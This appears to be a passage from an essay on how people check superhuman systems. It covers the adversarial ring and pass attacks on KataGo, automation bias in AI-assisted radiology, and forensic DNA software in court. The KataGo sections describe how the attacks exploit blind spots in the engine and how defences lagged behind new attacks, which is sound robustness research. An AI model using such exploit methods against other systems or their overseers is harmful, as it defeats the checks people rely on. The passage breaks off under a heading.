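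KataGo learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its weights. The adversary began by playing at random and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against early versions and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

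The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary had found positions in which KataGo passed too soon. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% when it was about to lose. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

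They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary, which was much harder to stop. This one builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same empty points repeatedly as information travels around the loop, and so rates the ring as very safe.

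KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary at 4,096 visits, far more visits than it needs to beat any human. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet when Wang and colleagues put the adversary on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a novice. An Elo rating calculated only from its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would place it some 620 points above KataGo. Such ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C, which does not hold here.

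Two simple ways to check a move, searching longer and asking another engine, were also unreliable. A search of 500,000 visits was enough to find a winning move in eight of ten losing positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Asking another engine would not have been safe either. Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, lost 6.1% and 3.5% of their games to an adversary that had never trained against them, and people using the same strategy have beaten several more.

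One of those people was Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

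Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start and extra time when he played KataGo in July 2026, because people can no longer compete with the best Go programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that he lost the first game badly, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. Shin needed the two stones when playing ordinary Go, although a weaker player who knew about the flaw could give KataGo nine.

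### Why nobody had found the flaw

By the time of the attack, professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for years to practise and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before, and they learned of it only when their adversary found it. Rings of this kind are very rare in normal play. KataGo trained mostly against itself, and nothing in that training would have led it to set a trap that it couldn't recognise.

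A long record of wins does not rule out such a flaw. If an engine wins 1,000 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about three games in a thousand against opponents like those it has faced. The record gives no such limit for an opponent who is looking for a way to make the engine fail. More games of the usual kind would have tightened the estimate without revealing the flaw.

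Trust in the engine may have made discovery even less likely. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Shin's second game, says that when an AI leaves a weak group undefended, strong players are almost certain it has an answer ready, so they avoid the fight. This is nearly always sensible, but players can't tell whether KataGo has neglected a ring because it has misjudged the danger or because it has read further ahead. Players who defer to it will leave the ring alone in both cases.

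### The defences

After seeing the attack, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, and from December 2022 about 0.08% of its practice games started from one. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its strength after further training against the new networks. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences. They alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. The table gives the attackers' results, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

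| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
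| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking a stone back. The other attacks all use rings of stones, whose shapes differ in ways that people barely notice but that the networks failed to generalise across. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, KataGo's type of network can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots.

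The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. Finding the next attack before somebody else did was harder, and in the nine-round experiment this search took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Training against a much wider range of attacks might close the gap, but none of the three defences did so.

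KataGo's exploitable weakness hardly matters to a player reviewing her game, because its advice in ordinary positions is still far better than a professional's and her opponent was not trying to exploit it. The weakness would matter a great deal if money or safety depended on KataGo's moves and other people could choose the positions it faced.

### Learning from the machine

Pelrine could predict KataGo's mistakes because he had studied an adversary's games. If experts could learn as much from the superhuman program itself, they might be able to check its moves instead of deferring to them.

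Go players learn from engines. Dharna and colleagues quote Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. During training, it rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which top players now study. But players may have adopted these openings mainly because the program wins with them, which would still be deference.

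In an experiment published in *PNAS*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity on lines of play it preferred with its activity on worse ones, and treated patterns that separated the two as candidate concepts. They kept concepts that human games did not seem to contain and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four elite grandmasters then tried positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions. Ciancarini and Pareschi treat the grandmasters' improvement as evidence that knowledge can pass from a superhuman program to human experts.

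The evidence is thin because only four players took part, and without a control group it is hard to separate learning the concepts from getting used to unusual puzzles. The scoring is a more basic problem for oversight, because the experiment counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. A grandmaster who learned perfectly under that scoring would agree with AlphaZero even where it was wrong. The training could help her understand a strange move without teaching her when to reject one.

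Pelrine's training had the opposite aim and required only modest skill. Tseng and colleagues say people who understand the ring attack can easily tell novices how to defend against it. A novice could therefore spot an error that KataGo misses after searching a billion positions, but only because someone had already built a program to find it.

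## Radiology: experts given wrong AI suggestions

Hospitals expect radiologists who use AI to look at each scan themselves and decide whether the AI has read it correctly. Few people who consult a chess engine still try to check its moves this way. Researchers can test how well radiologists catch the AI's errors by mixing wrong suggestions in with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept.

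### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

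| Readers | Number | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates hold for the last 40 mammograms, the three groups got about 62%, 64% and 71% of them right. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases, so copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, and most of the readers would have done better that way. They accepted many wrong suggestions, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

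The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. Because the readers always saw a suggestion, the gap between the columns combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help given by right ones.

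The basic finding was partly known already. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work on computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught without the software. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that American clinics adopted this software widely, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the benefit everyone had assumed.

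AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes another experiment led by Pesapane, this one with subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI, but the researchers had shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the advice in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it before making their own judgement, and gave up a correct first reading for it in 34% when they saw it afterwards. The order made very little difference, though Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's.

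Adding heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the AI, cut both rates by about half. This may overstate how much heatmaps help with genuine errors. The researchers had altered the AI's recommendations, so if the heatmaps still reflected its original reading, the two would sometimes not have matched, whereas a real AI mistake would produce no such mismatch. The interface in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also displayed heatmaps, as a figure in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows, but its users were still badly misled.

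### Cancers the AI missed

Commercial tools often mark suspicious regions instead of proposing a category. When such a tool misses a cancer, it leaves that part of the image unmarked, so the radiologist has no wrong statement to disagree with.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied these misses with ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. Half of the readers had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, reread them with a commercial tool that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Pathology results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

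On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of harm than Dratsch and colleagues' figures, because the same people read the same images both ways. Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes paused on points in these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues think reduced search led to the missed cancers. But the readers' eyes paused only about 6% less often, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

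On the 14 cases with false alarms, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although you might expect false alarms to lower it. Without AI, the readers wanted to recall nearly four in five of these women, so the images must have looked suspicious to people too. The scores beside the AI's marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with it. A reader might well take a score of 35 to mean "probably nothing", though the experiment did not test this.

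An AI can lower radiologists' sensitivity on the cancers it misses and raise it on those it finds. If it misses one cancer in ten, a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would offset. Taib and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the AI helps or harms overall in practice, because they deliberately chose a set of cases in which the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers.

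Evidence from routine screening is favourable. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it does not show how readers behaved when the AI was wrong, but any harm of the kind Taib and colleagues measured was evidently smaller than the gains. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports a smaller experiment in which 12 radiologists read more accurately with AI and spent longer looking at the regions that contained real lesions.

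### False alarms and experience

Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. Less experienced readers may find this harder. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine readers 20 scans of brain arteries. A commercial AI had marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Half the scans had at least one false alarm.

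The three least experienced readers were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the spots the AI wrongly flagged were not aneurysms. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. For three qualified radiologists, the number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant, and for three specialists it stayed at 19. With three people in each group, this is weak evidence that experience protects against false alarms. The very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still followed many wrong suggestions.

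The trainees also gained the most from the AI. With it, the share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, so their readiness to accept its suggestions both helped and hurt them in the same session. The researchers had picked scans on which the AI gave false alarms or correct detections, so the experiment provides little evidence about aneurysms the AI misses. Many of the readers said they were not much concerned about such misses because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything. Readers who assume this are likely to search an unmarked scan less carefully.

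Some radiologists are more likely to correct an AI's error than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who had made the first reading and 13.6% when they didn't. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that a first reader had correctly marked, and their final decisions were less accurate when the AI made the first reading (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

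### An accurate AI that hardly helped

Experiments built around an AI's mistakes can't show whether radiologists trust it too much overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used a broader range of cases in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruiting 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

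Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their error, by 4%. With the AI, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Its predictions improved accuracy when it was confident that a finding was absent, and reduced accuracy when it was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there.

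*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data using 15 findings, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two. It found a small gain, from 90.1% of judgements correct to 90.6%, so the AI seems to have helped very little rather than not at all. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more.

The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so the radiologists evidently knew things that the AI did not. They lost this advantage when they combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment themselves.

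### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. It works with odds, so that a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds the radiologist gives the finding before she sees the AI's prediction. "AI's evidence" is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable that prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. Automation bias, which is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, appears here as a b larger than d. Automation neglect, which is giving it too little weight, appears as a b smaller than d.

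The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, which indicates strong automation neglect. If the AI's evidence should multiply a radiologist's odds by 10, a weight of 0.26 means it multiplies them by only 1.8.

Neglect alone can't explain why some readings got worse, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

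Suppose that pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at the patient. The X-ray has a shadow that is three times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The patient's history points the other way, being five times as likely without pneumonia as with it. The radiologist's odds are

3 × 1/5 = 0.6,

a probability of 37.5%. The AI has only the image and, because of the same shadow, predicts pneumonia with a probability of 75%. This tells the radiologist nothing new, so she should stay at 37.5%. If she takes it for fresh evidence, she multiplies by three again:

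3 × 3 × 1/5 = 1.8,

or 64%. She now thinks that the patient probably has pneumonia, and the only thing that has changed is that she has counted one shadow twice.

With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, her odds would be 0.6^0.88 × 3^0.26, or about 0.85, which is a probability of 46%. She would still move in the wrong direction, but not far enough to change her diagnosis, because giving the AI too little weight would offset most of the double counting.

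*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this. If a person and an AI are equally good and share a fraction λ of their evidence, the ideal reasoner gives each of them a weight of 1/(1 + λ). With no overlap both get full weight, and with complete overlap each gets half, so two identical opinions count as one. If people ignore the overlap, a more accurate AI can make the final decision worse because it gives them more evidence to count twice. Teaching them to trust the AI fully can also make the decision worse.

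Double counting may also explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain finding and the AI predicts a 30% probability for a particular patient. Taken on its own, this is evidence for the finding, because 30% is well above 10%. But the radiologist may already have taken into account whatever faint sign led to the prediction, in which case a prediction of only 30% should often make her less confident. For predictions between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their probabilities, although an ideal reasoner would on average have lowered them.

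The formula may be wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict. Two other formulas predicted people's changes of mind better than one of the type that Agarwal and colleagues used. When the AI's verdict contradicted very confident people, they changed their minds more than that type of formula allows. The verdict was only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", whereas the radiologists saw probabilities, so the result may not apply to them. Agarwal and colleagues' practical recommendation does not depend on the formula, because they calculated it directly from how accurate the readings were.

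### One reader for each case

The recommendation concerns a hospital that runs the AI on every X-ray first. Depending on the prediction, the hospital can let the AI decide or give the case to a radiologist, with or without showing her the prediction. A radiologist's reading costs about $10, and the AI's costs nothing. The best policy minimises the combined cost of errors and radiologists' time.

When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, radiologists do better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, and seeing its prediction makes them worse. There is little reason to involve both in either situation. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists should handle no more than about half of the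 cases however high that cost rises, and most of those without the AI. The version of this policy that made the fewest errors would also save radiologists' time worth $4.90 per case.

This conflicts with US regulatory practice, where most approved AI tools support a clinician rather than decide alone. It also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. Ideal reasoners would read many of the expensive cases together with the AI, so training that stopped radiologists from double counting would change the policy. Radiologists might also adapt in less helpful ways. One who knew the rules could infer that the AI was unsure about any case she received without a prediction.

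Under such a policy, nobody checks the AI's answers in the cases it decides alone. The hospital would trust the system's track record, as chess players do, and would have to keep that record up to date. Hall quotes an editorial by the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser, who recommends that every institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. An update to the AI or to the mammography machine can change the system's accuracy, and even experienced radiologists who are used to good results may not notice the change.

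### A panel as the answer key

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, because they had no ground truth for their X-rays. The specialists read each X-ray along with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The result that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists therefore means that it agreed with this panel more closely than those radiologists did.

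The researchers had good reasons to use a panel, since most of these findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already worry them. The results also held up under other ways of combining the experts' opinions, and in a subset of cases where the panel was clearly for or against a finding. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on borderline cases, but these checks can't detect errors that all five specialists shared.

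As in Manheim's example of the unseen cancer, anything the AI correctly detected and the whole panel missed counted against it. The AI may therefore be better than its score suggests, and the radiologists may have lost more accuracy by neglecting it, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. Taib et al. and Sossavi et al. avoided this problem by using pathology results and years of follow-up.

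### Too much trust and too little

Radiologists seem to trust AI too much in some of these experiments and too little in others, partly because the researchers measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues and Taib and colleagues reported how readers did when the AI was wrong. Giving its advice any weight does harm in those cases, so even readers who trusted it exactly as much as it deserved would have done worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave the AI across all their cases, right and wrong, and found it was too low. These findings are compatible because a radiologist who gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 will still move towards its answer when it is mistaken.

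A drop in accuracy on wrong advice therefore does not by itself establish automation bias. We also need to know how often the advice is wrong and how much the same trust improves accuracy when the advice is right. The planted errors made up 30% of the suggestions in two of the experiments, and the AI was wrong in almost half of Taib and colleagues' cases. Trust that is excessive at those rates could be about right in a clinic where the AI errs much less often. People do notice errors to some extent. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested radiographers and students with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays, and the participants' trust in it had fallen by the end.

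The tasks differed too. A reader can give a probability partial weight by moving her own estimate some of the way towards it, and Agarwal and colleagues could measure how far she moved. She can only accept or reject a category, so a little too much trust may be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. An unmarked region is harder still to weigh, because it may not strike her as advice at all. (Why people in many professions stop checking is the subject of a later section, but the habit isn't specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it came under the name of an AI or of a human expert.)

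In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the same radiologists rejected correct AI suggestions and accepted wrong ones, so telling them to trust AI more, or less, would not have solved the problem. They needed some way to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. How well radiologists can do this seems to depend on the kind of mistake. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, which a trained eye can often recognise, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

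## DNA mixture software in court

A DNA analyst who doubts a program's answer about a mixed sample often cannot check it by eye, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI can look at the scan again. According to Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, mixtures of DNA from three or more people are generally too difficult for anyone to interpret unaided. Laboratories use probabilistic genotyping programs for them. The most common one in the United States is STRmix, which government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed. TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, is older and features in several of the leading court cases. Juries hear the programs' results in murder trials, and usually no one ever learns for certain whether the program was right.

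### From a mixture to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories examine about two dozen places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a person's type at a locus is a pair of repeat counts, such as 12,14. The laboratory copies these stretches of DNA millions of times and sorts the copies by length. This produces a chart with a peak for each allele, and the peak is taller when the sample contained more DNA with that allele.

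One person's DNA produces one or two peaks at a locus. In a mixture, the peaks overlap, and the chart does not show whose they are. When there is very little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add a peak (drop-in). Copying the DNA also creates small false peaks beside the real ones.

Suppose that a gun carries DNA from its owner, whose type at one locus is 14,16, and a much smaller amount from one other person. The chart has tall peaks at 14 and 16, with the one at 14 slightly taller, and a small peak at 12. The police suspect a man whose type is 12,14. A program would proceed roughly like this:

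1. It lists the types that the second person could have. Ignoring drop-in, he must have a 12. His other allele could be a second 12, or hidden under one of the owner's peaks, or missing because it dropped out.
2. It gives each type a weight, according to how probable these peaks would be if he had that type. The best fit is 12,14, because it also explains the extra height at 14.
3. It multiplies each weight by the share of the population with that type, and adds up the results.
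4. It divides the weight of the suspect's type by this total.

With invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Second person's type | Weight | Share of population | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,14 | 1 | 4% | 0.040 |
| 12,16 | 0.25 | 4% | 0.010 |
| 12,12 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 12 and an allele that dropped out | 0.1 | 10% | 0.010 |
| No 12 | 0 | 81% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.065 |

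likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.065 ≈ 15

The peaks are about 15 times more probable if the suspect is the second person than if an unrelated stranger is. For a suspect of type 12,16, this ratio would have been about 4. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the suspect having contributed.

Different loci are nearly independent, so the program multiplies their ratios. Eleven loci like this one would give a combined ratio of about 11 trillion.

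In real cases, everyone's type is usually uncertain, and so is the amount of DNA each person left. There are far too many combinations to list, so the program searches them at random. It proposes a set of types and amounts, calculates what peaks they would produce, and tends to keep proposals that fit the chart better. After many thousands of steps, the types where the search has spent the most time get the highest weights. STRmix runs eight of these searches at once and calculates how well they agree. John Buckleton, one of its developers, testified in Caneiro's case that about one time in ten, one of the eight diverges from the others.

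An analyst still judges whether the sample is good enough to use, which peaks are real and how many people contributed. At Bode Technology, a private laboratory that tested evidence in the case, STRmix often rejected a mixture as implausible when the analyst entered too few contributors. Entering too many lowered the likelihood ratios for people who had left only a little DNA.

### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

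The ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. How probable the hypotheses themselves are depends also on everything else that is known about the case:

odds after the DNA evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000 and, before considering the DNA, each of 10,001 men, including the defendant, is equally likely to have been the source. The DNA evidence then raises the odds that the defendant was the source from 1:10,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%. A juror who hears "a thousand times more probable" may easily think the probability is 99.9%.

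Judges can make this mistake too. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, defines the ratio as the probability that the defendant contributed divided by the probability that a stranger did. That is correct only if the two were equally probable before anyone looked at the DNA.

With a ratio in the trillions, the starting odds hardly matter. Even if the suspect were one of eight billion possible sources, a ratio of 11.5 trillion would make the odds more than 1,000 to 1 that the DNA was his. But this assumes the alternative source is an unrelated stranger. A brother shares many of the suspect's alleles, so the ratio against a brother would be far smaller.

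It also assumes that nothing went wrong before the program ran. If a laboratory mixes up samples and produces a false match once in 100,000 cases, the evidence is worth a ratio of at most about 100,000, whatever the program reports. Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reported in August 2026 that a flaw in the software most American crime laboratories use to read DNA evidence allowed nearly undetectable changes to its files. A genotyping program given an altered file could calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer.

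Even a certain match would show only whose DNA it was, not how it got there or whether that person committed a crime.

### Mixtures of known composition

Nobody later reveals who touched the gun, so the software's likelihood ratio can't be checked against the outcome, as a hurricane forecast can. A conviction can't serve as ground truth, because the jury may have relied on the ratio. A guilty plea has the same problem if the defendant pleaded guilty after learning that the jury would hear the ratio.

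Some casework results can be cross-checked. Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering four members of his family, and Judge Lemieux had to decide whether the jury could hear the STRmix results. Lemieux pointed to a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home. STRmix and an earlier manual analysis by the state police had both linked DNA on the jeans to the same person. This agreement is reassuring, but only about samples that a person can also interpret, and laboratories need STRmix most for samples that are too difficult to interpret manually.

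Trust in the programs therefore rests mainly on tests with mixtures that laboratories make from the DNA of known people. The program makes an error if it gives a ratio above 1 to someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, or below 1 to someone whose DNA is. One study combined results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. According to Buckleton, STRmix results had been compared with people who had not contributed to the mixture a total of nine billion times.

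These tests are limited because the laboratory knows who contributed but not what the ratio should have been. If a program gives a true contributor a ratio of a billion where a better program would give a thousand, the test counts both ratios as correct.

Testers can partly check the software's ratios by counting how often non-contributors get high ones. A result with a correct ratio of 1,000 is, by definition, 1,000 times rarer among non-contributors than among contributors. So if the ratios are right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and no more than one in a million should get a ratio of a million or higher. Testers can't check ratios in the trillions this way, because that would take trillions of comparisons.

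The independence of the tests is also disputed. Lemieux treated the laboratories' results as independent of STRmix's developers, reasoning that analysts are employees with no stake in whether a program succeeds. His own account of the Union County prosecutor's laboratory makes this less convincing. When that laboratory first validated STRmix, it prepared the mixtures and reviewed the charts, but the developers' institute ran the program and produced all the graphs. The Appellate Division thought that law enforcement laboratories also had an interest in keeping such programs in use. More persuasive evidence comes from a study that did not involve the developers, in which STRmix's results changed little when one laboratory's known mixtures were run with another laboratory's settings.

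### The flaw in New York's program

Testing did not prevent a serious problem in New York. The city's medical examiner's office had built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors used its results in thousands of cases. The office resisted disclosing the source code until a federal judge ordered it to. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who often works on criminal cases, then examined the code.

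He found that FST did not work as the office had described. When certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped the data for whole loci from the calculation without telling the user. Neither the publications about FST nor the validation materials mentioned this behavior, and someone may have added it after the validation.

Leaving out a locus raises the overall ratio if the evidence there pointed away from the defendant, and lowers the ratio if the evidence pointed towards him. The Appellate Division accepted that the flaw had led FST to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. A test with known mixtures could easily miss an error like this, because most contributors would still get ratios above 1 and most non-contributors would still get ratios below 1.

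The office later stopped using FST, a decision the Appellate Division linked to the code review. *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*, an article by the law firm Patterson Belknap, attributes it instead to FST's failure to meet the requirements of the FBI's national DNA database. As the title indicates, a federal appeals court allowed FST evidence anyway.

### Pickett and access to the code

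The New York flaw was important in Corey Pickett's case. The police arrested him after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. At the time, New Jersey courts applied the Frye test, under which a judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code so they could challenge the software.

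Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert inspect the code under supervision and video surveillance, taking notes only by hand. Any breach would have meant an automatic $1 million fine. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, said that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through it. The judges concluded that if reading the code would take that long, an inspection with pen and paper was useless, and the defence needed a copy it could run and test.

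The court ordered Cybergenetics to give the defense access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, which would keep the code secret from competitors. The ruling covers novel genotyping software, and a defendant must first show a specific need for access. It rested partly on the view that computer science was one of the fields whose acceptance of the software mattered. Nobody outside the company had checked whether the code correctly implemented TrueAllele's published method.

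TrueAllele's 36 validation studies did not persuade the judges. Seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Many other courts had admitted TrueAllele, but the judges called this line of cases a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which had itself relied on two studies that Perlin co-wrote.

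The same caution applies to Cybergenetics' press release *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026). The rulings would be more impressive if each court had examined the program independently, because courts that follow one another tend to make the same errors. Winning an admissibility hearing also doesn't show that the program's answers are correct.

### Testing or reading the code

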